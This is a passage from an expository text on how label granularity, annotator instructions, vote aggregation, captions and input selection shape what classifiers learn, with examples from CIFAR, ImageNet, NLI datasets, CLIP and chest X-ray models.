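ratio = (average confusion between subclasses of different classes) / (average confusion between subclasses of the same class)

Fine labels tended to help more when the ratio was high. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they raised accuracy by 0.78 points when the two coarse classes were animals and vehicles. The gain was 2.78 points when Chen and colleagues instead put planes, cars, cats and deer in one coarse class and the other six classes in the second.

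Coarse labels sometimes did better. On the 20 groups of CIFAR-100, a network with one extra layer reached 86.3% with coarse labels, compared with 85.1% for the original network with fine labels. On the other four tasks, the extra layer made little difference or did harm. Errors in the fine labels could also cancel their benefit. When Chen and colleagues randomly scrambled CIFAR-10's subclass labels within each class, the 0.78-point gain from fine labels shrank to 0.13 points at a scrambling probability of 3% and became a 0.30-point loss at 10%.

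Hong and colleagues found similar limits on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things, where the final task was to sort the images into 11 broad groups. Pretraining on 1,103 biological categories reduced the error from 5.25% to 4.79%, and using 6,485 categories brought no further gain. Splitting the groups at random raised the error above 6%. They also created subclasses by clustering the images' CLIP representations. Clustering within each group helped slightly if there were few clusters, but clusters that could cut across the groups gave worse results than no subdivision. So finer labels help when they follow visible differences relevant to the final task.

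Finer classes also need enough examples. When Hong and colleagues split the 1,000 ImageNet categories into 2,000 to 8,000 clusters, the error did not improve on the original 23.3%, and random splits did about as well as the clusters. Each category has only about 1,000 images, which they think is too few to divide further. Kornblith and colleagues note that earlier studies of networks trained on parts of ImageNet, including one by Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), disagreed about whether the number of classes or the number of images per class matters more.

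### Neural collapse

The results so far suggest that coarse labels weaken the distinctions inside a class. Research on the last stage of training seems to imply that these distinctions can disappear. Classifiers often continue training after they have stopped making errors on the training examples, and Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, reviews what happens to the last hidden layer then. The representations of all training examples with the same label shrink towards a single point, their class average. The class averages also move as far apart as possible, until every pair forms the same angle around their common centre. With three classes the angle is 120 degrees, and with five it is about 104.

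Researchers measure the shrinking by comparing the scatter within classes to the scatter between them. Let h be the last-layer representation of an example, μₖ the average for its class, μ the average of the K class averages, and ᵀ the transpose, which turns a column of numbers into a row. Then

Σ_W = average over examples of (h − μₖ)(h − μₖ)ᵀ
Σ_B = average over classes of (μₖ − μ)(μₖ − μ)ᵀ
NC1 = (1/K) · trace(Σ_W Σ_B†)

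The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and † marks the pseudo-inverse, which takes the place of division. If the representation is a single number, NC1 is the variance within classes divided by K times the variance between them. Neural collapse means that NC1 approaches zero.

Some theorists explain the collapse by treating the last-layer representations as numbers that training can set freely. The loss then depends only on the labels, and the best solution puts all examples of a class at exactly the same point. If real networks reached that solution, no probe of the last layer could distinguish a Samoyed from a wolf after training with both labeled "white canine".

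However, subclasses can remain separate even when NC1 is small. Suppose two classes have their averages at −1 and +1, and each consists of two subclasses 0.05 to either side of its average, with almost no scatter of their own. The variance within classes is 0.0025 and the variance between them is 1, so NC1 is 0.00125. The classes have almost completely collapsed by this measure, but a threshold at +1 still separates the two subclasses of the second class perfectly.

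### Ten classes from five labels

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, found this kind of structure in real networks. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five, pairing airplanes with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until it made no errors on the training images and its representations showed neural collapse.

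To test whether the original classes were still distinguishable, Yang and colleagues compressed the last-layer representations to two dimensions with a method that keeps similar examples close together. A clustering program then divided each merged class into two groups, without access to the original labels. The researchers used these groups as labels to train a linear probe on the full representations. On the original test set, the probe identified the ten classes with more than 93% accuracy, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The researchers supplied only the number of clusters and the matching between clusters and class names.

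During training, the representations first formed ten clusters and only later drew together into five. The structure inside the five clusters was still there after 1,000 passes through the training data.

This is strong evidence against the idea that a network discards whatever its labels leave out. It is compatible with the theorem of Hong and colleagues, which assumes that the whole class shares a feature and that learning this feature removes most of the error before the rarer features can grow. The merged classes had too little in common for that. Airplanes and dogs, for example, share no obvious feature that cats and ships lack. To give both the right label, the network has to recognise airplanes by one set of features and dogs by another, and each set appears in half of the class. Training on the five labels therefore encouraged the network to learn most of what distinguishes the ten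 classes.

Yang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100 support this reading. They trained a ResNet-18 on the dataset's 20 official groups of similar classes. In the network's representation, buses, pickup trucks and trains stayed separate from bicycles and motorcycles, but bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together, as were crabs and lobsters. When they instead merged the 100 classes into 20 random groups, the original classes separated much better. A network trained on coarse labels is therefore most likely to lose the distinctions between similar things, which are also the things people are most likely to group under one label.

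The two results also measure different things. Hong and colleagues prove that the network's response to a subclass feature is too weak to decide its answer on a hard image. A probe can amplify a weak response if the noise is weaker still. Even in their ImageNet-21k experiment, a probe on the network pretrained with 38 labels sorted images into 1,000 categories with 57% accuracy, which means the network had kept much of the finer information.

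Yang and colleagues found the ten clusters in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG, an older convolutional design. Some learning rates and penalties on large weights also preserved the clusters better than others.

### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

Even when a network still represents a subclass, it can perform poorly on it, and a test that uses the same coarse labels will not show this. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this problem hidden stratification, in which a class contains unrecognised subclasses that affect how well the model works.

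Their best-known case concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat the condition by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. A radiologist who looked through the errors of an existing DenseNet-121 noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues therefore labelled the test images for drains and calculated the AUC (the ranking measure from the CheXpert experiment) for each subclass:

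| Collapsed lungs | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected treated cases. But a patient with a drain already has a diagnosis. A screening program would need to find the untreated cases, which can be fatal.

The label was correct for both subclasses, but it merged them, which made the drain a good predictor of the answer. The drain is a shortcut feature in the sense used earlier, except that an ordinary in-distribution test contains enough counterexamples to expose it. These go unnoticed because nobody has labelled them separately.

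A network can do worse on rare and subtle subclasses even when it doesn't rely on a shortcut. In a test on pelvic X-rays, a network that detected hip fractures had an overall AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 cervical ones (breaks in the neck of the thigh bone). By these figures, cervical fractures made up an eighth of all the fractures but more than half of the roughly 12 that the network missed.

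A model can also do badly on a common subclass. In a collection of X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands labelled "normal" or "abnormal", a DenseNet-169 had an AUC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with metal hardware such as screws, and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Hardware appeared in 11% of the abnormal cases and joint disease in 43%. But the signs of joint disease are subtle, and only 60% of those cases had originally been labelled abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that this failure matters much to patients, since joint disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding.

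### Finding subclasses that nobody labelled

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to look for such failures. In schema completion, experts list the important subclasses beforehand and label the test set accordingly, as with the hip fractures. This gives clear figures for each subclass, but it takes a lot of work and misses any subclass the experts did not think of. In error auditing, someone examines the model's mistakes for a pattern, which is how the radiologist discovered the role of the drains. An audit can reveal failures nobody expected, but it depends on the auditor noticing the pattern and may miss failures that are serious but rare.

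The third way is to let an algorithm search for the subclasses. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the last-layer representations of each class and compared clusters with high and low error rates. For collapsed lungs, a drain was present in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster, so a person comparing them would probably have noticed the difference. On the X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, the clusters had nearly the same shares of images with hardware or joint disease, and the researchers found nothing useful with this method.

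*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) explains why clustering can work. A network's answer depends only on its last-layer representation, so the network would be equally accurate on two subclasses whose representations had the same distribution. A difference in accuracy therefore implies that the subclasses are at least partly separable, and a larger difference implies better separation. Subclasses can also be separable without a difference in accuracy, as the merged CIFAR-10 classes were.

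A method called GEORGE clusters the representations within each class, then trains a new network to do well on the cluster where it performs worst. On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 63.3% to 76.2%, while overall accuracy fell from 97.3% to 95.7%. The clusters matched the true subclasses only roughly. The best match for water birds on land contained 91% of them, but they made up only 19% of that cluster. On photographs of faces, where the worst subclass was blond men, accuracy on that subclass rose from 40.3% to 53.7%, still far below the 89.3% achieved by training with the true subclass labels. Clustering the representations of a different, more broadly pretrained network raised it to 87.3%, but worked less well than the original method on the other datasets.

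Finding a subclass does not guarantee that retraining will improve performance on it. In photographs of skin lesions, 48% of the benign cases had a brightly coloured patch beside the lesion, which made them easy to recognise. In 70% of runs, GEORGE also found a cluster consisting mostly of benign lesions that doctors had needed a biopsy to diagnose. The AUC was 0.957 overall but 0.875 when the benign cases were limited to those that had needed a biopsy. Retraining on the clusters left the lower AUC essentially unchanged at 0.876.

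Clusters also have no names, so somebody still has to work out what their members have in common. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by starting from named properties. Hospitals often lack metadata such as the patient's age, the type of camera or the quality of the image when they use a model. The paper's method, CAPRA, estimates these properties from the image and corrects the estimated probabilities using a small set of images with known metadata. It then reports the model's errors for each estimated subgroup. On photographs of the retina, having metadata for 2% to 5% of the images gave most of the benefit.

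Li and colleagues also supplied the estimated subgroups to five existing training methods on three collections of medical images. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, improved in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and collection, and average accuracy improved in 11. The exception for worst-group accuracy was a method that retrains only the last layer, which fell from 77.7% to 74.5% on chest X-rays. Age produced the largest gap in accuracy for the retinal images, and the lesion's position on the body produced the largest gap for the skin images.

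CAPRA needs no metadata once a model is in use, but its developers must decide beforehand which properties to estimate. For chest X-rays, Li and colleagues chose the patient's sex and age and two details of how the image was taken, but did not include chest drains.

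## How annotators and their instructions shape the labels

After designers choose the classes, they write instructions for annotators, who are often paid per task over the internet. Several annotators label each example, and a rule combines their answers into the single label used in the loss. Any of these steps can add an unplanned pattern or drop a distinction that the annotators noticed.

### Sentences written to order

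Natural language inference is the task of judging whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either. To build SNLI and MultiNLI, two large datasets for this task, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. The workers therefore started from the label and wrote a hypothesis to fit it.

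The correct label depends on both the premise and the hypothesis, so a classifier that never sees the premise should do little better than guessing. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

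The classifier was exploiting annotation artefacts, patterns that the labelling process leaves in the data and that predict the label without requiring the intended task. To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues compared how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

Words such as "animal", "outdoors" and "some" indicated entailment; "tall", "sad" and "favorite" indicated neutral; and "nobody", "no" and "sleeping" indicated contradiction. These words look like the result of shortcuts annotators took to finish quickly. Replacing "dog" with "animal" gives a sentence that must be true, adding a detail gives one that might be true, and saying that someone is sleeping contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" also indicated contradiction, probably because so many premises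 described photographs of dogs.

A hypothesis's length also hinted at its label. About half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 tokens (roughly, words) were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments, perhaps because workers often wrote entailments by deleting words from the premise. The classifier must have combined many weak cues to reach 67% accuracy, since even the five words most typical of contradiction in SNLI each appeared in at most 3.2% of the contradictions.

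Some of the annotators' habits may have come from the instructions. The SNLI guidelines used the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and gave "There are animals outdoors" as a sample entailment. The sample neutral sentence had puppies running "to catch a stick", and workers often wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a purpose. Gururangan and colleagues think the example primed the workers, but they didn't test this by collecting new data with different instructions.

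The artefacts also affected networks that read both sentences. Gururangan and colleagues called a test example "easy" if the hypothesis-only classifier got it right and "hard" otherwise. The best of three networks scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The hard examples include many whose wording points to the wrong label, so a network that relies partly on wording should do worse on them. But 72.7% is far above chance for three labels, so the network must also have been comparing the sentences.

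Deleting the easy examples would replace one artefact with another. If researchers removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would appear only in the other two classes. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the labels instead, or changing the prompts and training that workers receive.

### The example in the instructions

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) tested the priming explanation more directly in *Don't Blame the Annotator*. For 14 datasets, most of them for question answering, they identified the most common word pattern in the instructions' examples and counted how often it appeared in the data workers produced. On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the instruction examples and about 61% of the collected ones. In MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time, every sample question about duration used "How long", as did 88% of the questions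 in the dataset, though "For how much time" would also have worked. For MC-TACO and one other dataset, the dominant pattern was much rarer in data gathered without examples in the instructions than in data gathered with them.

"How long" narrows the range of inputs that the network learns from but, unlike "nobody", doesn't reveal the answer. Parmar and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of the language model T5 only on questions that followed the pattern. Across the six collections used for both sizes, the smaller model scored an average of 8.6 points lower on questions without the pattern, and the larger one scored 4.4 points lower. Training on all the questions reduced the gaps to 5.2 and about 1.5 points. Part of the remaining gap may be because the questions without the pattern are harder.

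Datasets also carry traces of the individual people who wrote them. A few workers often write most of a dataset, and Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested what the language model BERT learns about them. It could often identify who had written a question. For the five most productive writers of CommonsenseQA, its F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. F1 combines the share of questions attributed to a writer that were really theirs with the share of that writer's questions the model found. When Geva and colleagues also gave BERT the writer's identity, its accuracy on another dataset, OpenBookQA, rose from 52.2% to 56.4%.

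Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on examples by writers whose work it had not trained on. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size, for all five groups of writers they tried. To check whether the new writers had simply written harder questions, they took the most productive writers one at a time and moved 10 to 30% of each writer's questions from the test set to the training set. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, so much of the difficulty came from the writer's unfamiliar style.

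MultiNLI, which has about 400,000 examples by 380 writers, was largely an exception. BERT struggled to identify individual writers, and moving their examples made little difference. Yet MultiNLI is full of the artefacts that Gururangan and colleagues found. Geva and colleagues recommend using different annotators for the training and test sets, but this exposes only personal habits, not shared ones, because a new worker who reads the same instructions is likely to write "nobody" too.

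### Confirming a proposed class

ImageNet's annotators only accepted or rejected labels that had already been proposed. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) explains that the dataset's creators chose classes from WordNet and searched for each name on several image search engines. The search term became the proposed label for every picture it returned. Workers then saw a description of the class and a grid of pictures, and selected the pictures that contained such an object. They were told to ignore clutter. A picture entered the dataset if enough workers selected it. The workers did not choose between classes or know what the other classes were.

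ImageNet's original annotators judged each proposed label in isolation, so a worker could truthfully confirm "desk" for a photograph that mainly shows a computer. Someone who cannot tell apart ImageNet's 24 breeds of terrier will probably confirm the wrong breed as readily as the right one. Tsipras and colleagues showed new annotators 10,000 ImageNet images with several candidate labels each. When the annotators judged each label in isolation, they selected another label at least as often as ImageNet's own for nearly 40% of the images. They selected far fewer labels when they had to choose the best one for the main object. So the form of the question caused much of the confusion, and the search engine often determined which of several acceptable labels an image received.

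More than a fifth of the images showed objects from at least two classes. For 650 of these 2,156 images, most annotators thought the main object was something other than what ImageNet's label named. Networks still predicted the official label for such images much more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random. Pictures of the pickelhaube, a spiked helmet, are a typical case. The wearer is usually in military uniform, which most people consider the main object. But pictures labelled "military uniform" rarely include the helmet, so a network that has learned which search term probably produced a picture can safely answer "pickelhaube" when both appear.

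For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues had five people judge each of several labels for about half of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which are used for testing. They kept the original label where all their models agreed with it. About 29% of the re-annotated images had more than one valid label, either because they showed several objects or because ImageNet has duplicate classes such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". They then calculated how often a classifier that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the official label. For "desktop computer" it would match 30% of the time, because most of these pictures also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Two of the best networks of the time matched it 71.1% of the time on the same images.

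That comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because a person would not choose at random between a computer and the desk under it. The 650 images from Tsipras and colleagues are better evidence, because the networks predicted the official label for them even though most people disagreed with it.

Single labels also distort the training signal. When a picture of a computer on a desk has only the label "desktop computer", the error for the "desk" score is 0 − p, where p is the network's probability for "desk", so training pushes that score down even though the desk is visible. The usual loss also forces all the probabilities to add up to 1. Beyer and colleagues instead gave each class its own yes-or-no loss, so that several could be probable at once, and removed the roughly 10% of training images whose labels contradicted a strong network's predictions. With both changes and training ten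 times as long, a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.0% to 78.5% on the original labels and from 82.5% to 84.1% on the corrected ones. Longer training alone gave 75.9% on the original labels and 81.6% on the corrected ones.

The number of labels an image should have depends on the instructions too. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 validation images with seven trained annotators. They first asked for every visible object, but some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide, so the answers depended on how hard each annotator looked. They then changed the rule to objects that stand out at first sight. They also had to rewrite class definitions and settle questions such as whether a toy gun is a gun. They found several valid classes in 33.3% of the images, compared with 14.9% in the labels of Beyer and colleagues. About 12% of the original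 labels were wrong, including the labels on the 3.8% of images that showed no object from any of the thousand classes.

With the new labels, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while that of EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's own labels, hardly changed (91.3% to 91.4%). Among images with a single valid label, EVA-02 scored 96.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 80.9% when the old label was right. When the old label was wrong, GPT-5.4 gave the corrected answer 46% of the time and EVA-02 36%. EVA-02 may have learned some of the original procedure's mistakes along with the classes, which would explain this pattern. However, the annotators could see suggestions from other models while they worked, which may have influenced some of the new labels.

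### What a majority vote discards

When several people label the same example, researchers usually keep the most common answer. Suppose ten people look at a blurred photograph, and six say "cat" while four say "dog". The majority label is "cat", just as if all ten had agreed. A soft label keeps the proportions, here 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog".

The loss for a yes-or-no question works with fractions as well as with 0 and 1, and the error is still y − p, where p is the network's probability for "cat". Only y differs between the two kinds of label:

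| Network's probability for "cat" | Error with the majority label (y = 1) | Error with the soft label (y = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| 0.6 | +0.4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | +0.1 | −0.3 |

Training on the majority label strengthens whatever looks like a cat in this photograph and weakens whatever looks like a dog, and it never quite stops. With the soft label, this stops when the predicted probability of cat, p, reaches 0.6, and reverses above that. Training on the ten votes as separate examples gives the same average signal as the soft label. At p = 0.9, the six cat votes each give an error of +0.1 and the four dog votes each give −0.9, which averages −0.3. Training on one randomly chosen vote at a time also gives this signal on average, but with more noise.

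If the label is still decided by majority vote, asking more people hides more of their disagreement, even though a larger group measures that disagreement more accurately. For example, suppose 60% of people would say "cat" for each of many ambiguous photographs, and a new group judges each one. With groups of ten, and ties broken at random, "cat" wins about 73% of the time, so a network trained on the majority labels learns to answer 0.73. With groups of 51, "cat" wins about 93% of the time.

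Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 human judgements of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, about 51 per image. They trained eight types of convolutional network on these images, once with the official labels and once with the full distribution of human answers for each image (soft labels). They tested the networks on CIFAR-10's usual 50,000 training images and on several collections that resemble CIFAR-10 progressively less. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.4% to 51.4% on the most distant collection, in which, for example, zebras counted as horses. The networks trained on soft labels were also much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

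The improvement might have come from softer labels of any kind, which discourage extreme confidence. To test this, Peterson and colleagues fine-tuned trained networks with several alternatives and measured the logarithmic loss of their outputs against human answers for images left out of training. For a VGG network, the loss fell from 0.54 with the official labels to 0.42 with one average human distribution for each class, and to 0.34 with each image's own distribution. So more than half of the improvement came from information about which classes people generally confuse, and the rest came from information about how they judged the particular image. Single votes drawn from each image's distribution worked about as well as the full distribution, with a loss of 0.35.

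CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels wide, so people disagree about them mainly because they can't see clearly. In language tasks, people may disagree because they read a sentence differently or hold different values. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) points out that even experts persistently disagree about natural language inference, and argues that the distribution of their answers is the correct target whenever disagreement is systematic. Soft labels help a model reproduce that distribution. In *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), the distance between a model's outputs and the annotators' answers (the KL divergence) was 0.356 with soft labels and 0.575 with majority labels.

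It is less certain that soft labels improve the answers themselves. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) concerns arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. Annotators often disagree about whether a text contains such an argument, and majority voting tends to label the disputed cases "none". A model trained on soft labels found 70.6% of the implicit arguments, compared with 60.8% for one trained on majority-vote labels, although the two also differed in their training objective. On hate speech, *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports no significant gain from soft labels on any group of disputed posts. About 70% of the predictions on such posts matched the majority. A third model, with a separate output for each annotator, was the most accurate on undisputed posts and the least accurate on disputed ones. However, it averaged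 its outputs before answering, which can again cancel out minority views.

A network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 still answers "cat", so a test that counts only the top answer cannot measure what the soft label added. The probabilities are not always informative either. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) studied comments in several Arabic dialects that annotators had judged for sexism. It found that soft labels and annotator-specific training changed which comments the models and people agreed on more than they changed the overall level of agreement. Models trained on soft labels were only slightly better at picking out disputed comments than a baseline that weighs individual words.

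### What captions leave out

For CLIP and similar networks, an image's label is its caption. The network turns the image and the caption into two lists of numbers, and training makes these lists more alike for true pairs than for mismatched pairs in the same batch. A detail in the image affects training only if it helps match the image with its caption, so training does little to make the network encode details that people rarely mention.

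Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, use linguistics to predict which details captions leave out. People try to be informative and brief, so they write "a cat and a dog" without saying which is on the left, write "a group of cats" without counting them, and hardly ever mention that a picture contains no parrots. Linguists call such omissions reporting bias. To measure it, Kamath and colleagues searched captions for keywords and checked samples by hand. In LAION, a collection of two billion captioned images from the web, they estimate that 0.1% of captions describe a spatial relation visible in the image, 0.1% a negation, 0.2% a relation in time such as "before", and 1.7% a count, compared with 3.2% that contain the word "black".

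OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on LAION, does poorly on the same distinctions. One of its largest models picked the correct spatial description out of four 26% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It chose correctly between "before" and "after" 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better at counting, the most frequent of the four distinctions in the captions, with 60% accuracy compared with 11% for guessing, although the test images came from LAION itself.

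The model scored 13% on negation, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Each question offered four captions of the form "a photo of a chair that is not red", and three of them named a property the object did have. A model that ignores "not" tends to pick one of those three wrong captions, so it does worse than guessing.

Larger models and more data made little difference. Across 32 OpenCLIP models, more computation did not improve spatial or temporal reasoning, but it helped very slightly with negation and somewhat with counting. A larger dataset contains more captions, but the people who write them leave out the same things.

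Instructions can change what people write. Kamath and colleagues gave the same 100 photographs to caption writers with four different sets of instructions, three of them from existing datasets, and counted the captions that contained each kind of information:

| Instructions | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (no special requests) | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (counts and positions) | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
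| PixMo (counts and positions) | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| Kamath and colleagues (all four) | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

Writers mostly included only what they were instructed to include. To test whether this could help a model, Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, which answers questions about images, on two sets of about 26,000 examples. Counting accuracy was 50.7% with the set in which 6.9% of examples involved counting, and 54.4% with the set in which 39% did. The gain is small, but it came from little fine-tuning, and nobody has yet trained a large model from scratch on captions collected this way.

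The best commercial models Kamath and colleagues tested date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. OpenAI's o1 already reached 98% on spatial relations, compared with 65% on negation. Its training data are secret, so we can't tell from the scores whether better captions made the difference.

Researchers disagree about how much of the trouble with negation comes from a lack of training captions that contain it. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) found that CLIP answered 82% of questions correctly on one collection when the right caption said what the image included, but only 3% when it said what the image did not include. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of pretraining captions contain a negation, and *Know "No" Better* (2025) reports that many of these do not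 match the picture. Alhamoud and colleagues also found support for the data explanation: fine-tuning CLIP on millions of synthetic captions with negations raised its recall in image searches with negated queries by 10%.

*Bi-MCQ* (2026) disputes that explanation and blames the way these networks compare images and text. The training task may be too easy. In a batch of unrelated pictures, the nouns are usually enough to find the right caption, so a network can ignore the word "no" and still usually choose correctly. This would limit the benefit of additional captions unless the batch contained captions that differed only in the negation. The fine-tuning approach has other weaknesses. In tests by Alhamoud and colleagues, ConCLIP, an earlier model trained on negated captions built from templates, did no better overall than the original CLIP. According to *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem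 in Vision-Language Models* (2026), some models fine-tuned on synthetic negations start to associate queries with unrelated images.

### Labels written by models

Models now write many of the labels and captions used to train other models, and they can inherit the habits of human writers. GPT-4 wrote much of the text used to train LLaVA-1.5. Counting words appeared in 12.4% of that text, but Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 6.0% of it contained a real count of something visible in the image. Many of the other uses of counting words were mistakes, and some of the spatial descriptions confused left with right. These errors, unlike the omissions in human captions, train the next model to give wrong answers.

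The results are better when the model only has to read text. The labelling program behind CheXpert searched radiologists' reports for set phrases, and later programs needed separate training for each use. *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation* (2025) describes how a large language model can do the same work from a written prompt. *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025) reports that GPT-4o extracted 98.6% of 61,488 labels correctly from reports on X-rays of the arm and shoulder. Image classifiers trained on its labels performed well, and the uncertainty expressed in the reports did not affect their performance, but in CheXpert the way uncertain findings were treated had mattered for two of the five conditions.

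Models can also correct older labels. Yamagishi (2026), in *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, used GPT-5.4 to relabel 24,434 reports from CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans, for 18 abnormalities. The new labels agreed with the old ones in 96.4% of cases. Most abnormalities are absent from most scans, so much of that agreement is expected by chance; the published statistics imply about 69%. A radiologist reviewed some of the roughly 16,000 disagreements and preferred GPT-5.4's label in 72 of 97 general cases and in 91 of 99 cases concerning enlarged lymph nodes. On 100 reports that Yamagishi labelled by hand, a majority vote among several language models did best. Voting suits this task better than it suits judgements of hate speech, because a report usually has one correct reading and the models' errors are mostly noise.

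Labels that take little effort to produce also make finer classes practical. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) used a language model to label chest X-ray reports and then trained a smaller model on those labels, which made it possible to increase the number of findings from 13 to 76.

All these labels describe the report, so a model that reads it perfectly still misses whatever the radiologist overlooked or left out. Agreement between two models doesn't prove that a label is right either, because two labellers with the same instructions can make the same mistake. In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026), a second automatic labeller checked the first, but it had instructions to follow the first one's conventions, and no clinician validated either.

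Models are not yet reliable enough to label photographs alone. Volkov and colleagues describe a test on difficult ImageNet images where GPT-4o disagreed with trained annotators. The annotators adopted its answer or added it to their own in about half of the cases, and were right to reject it in the rest. The researchers therefore recommend showing people the model's suggestions but leaving the final decision to them. They also warn against using a model's labels to test models of the same kind, because a high score may only mean that the models make similar errors.

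## Choosing the inputs and the variations to ignore

A network can learn a labeled distinction only if its inputs reveal it. People select features before training when they decide which measurements to record, how far to shrink an image and how to crop it. During training, the network selects among the remaining features by strengthening those that reduce the error.

Designers sometimes remove an input because they don't want the network to use it. The medical-cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not receive the patients' race, for example, but reproduced a racial difference anyway. Removing an attribute A stops a network from learning about it only if the remaining inputs X carry no information about A:

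p(A | X) = p(A) for every X

Suppose two hospitals each supply half of a collection of X-rays, and 30% of patients at one and 2% at the other have pneumonia. The designers delete the hospital's name, but a mark in the corner of the image still indicates the right hospital 90% of the time. Using only the mark, a network can predict a 27.2% chance of pneumonia (0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 2%) for images with the first hospital's mark and 4.8% for images with the second's. The gap between these predictions is 80% of the gap between the hospitals' pneumonia rates, even though the network has learned nothing about lungs.

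### The hospital in the X-ray

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found this problem in real data. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. They fine-tuned a DenseNet-121, pretrained on ImageNet, on images from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and measured the AUC on new patients:

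| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | **0.931** | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources was no better at either hospital than the network trained on that hospital alone, yet its AUC on the combined test was 0.931. The combined test also compares patients with pneumonia from one hospital with patients without it from the other, and knowing the hospital is usually enough to rank such a pair correctly. The published figures imply that about 92% of the test images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, using no information about the lungs, therefore has an AUC of (0.92 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.86.

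Training on both sources also gave the best result in Indiana, so the extra images may have helped. But the Indiana data had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the margin of error is wide (0.745 to 0.885).

To isolate the effect of the hospital, Zech and colleagues drew new samples of 10,000 patients from each of the two training hospitals. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided:

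| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, both hospitals combined | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
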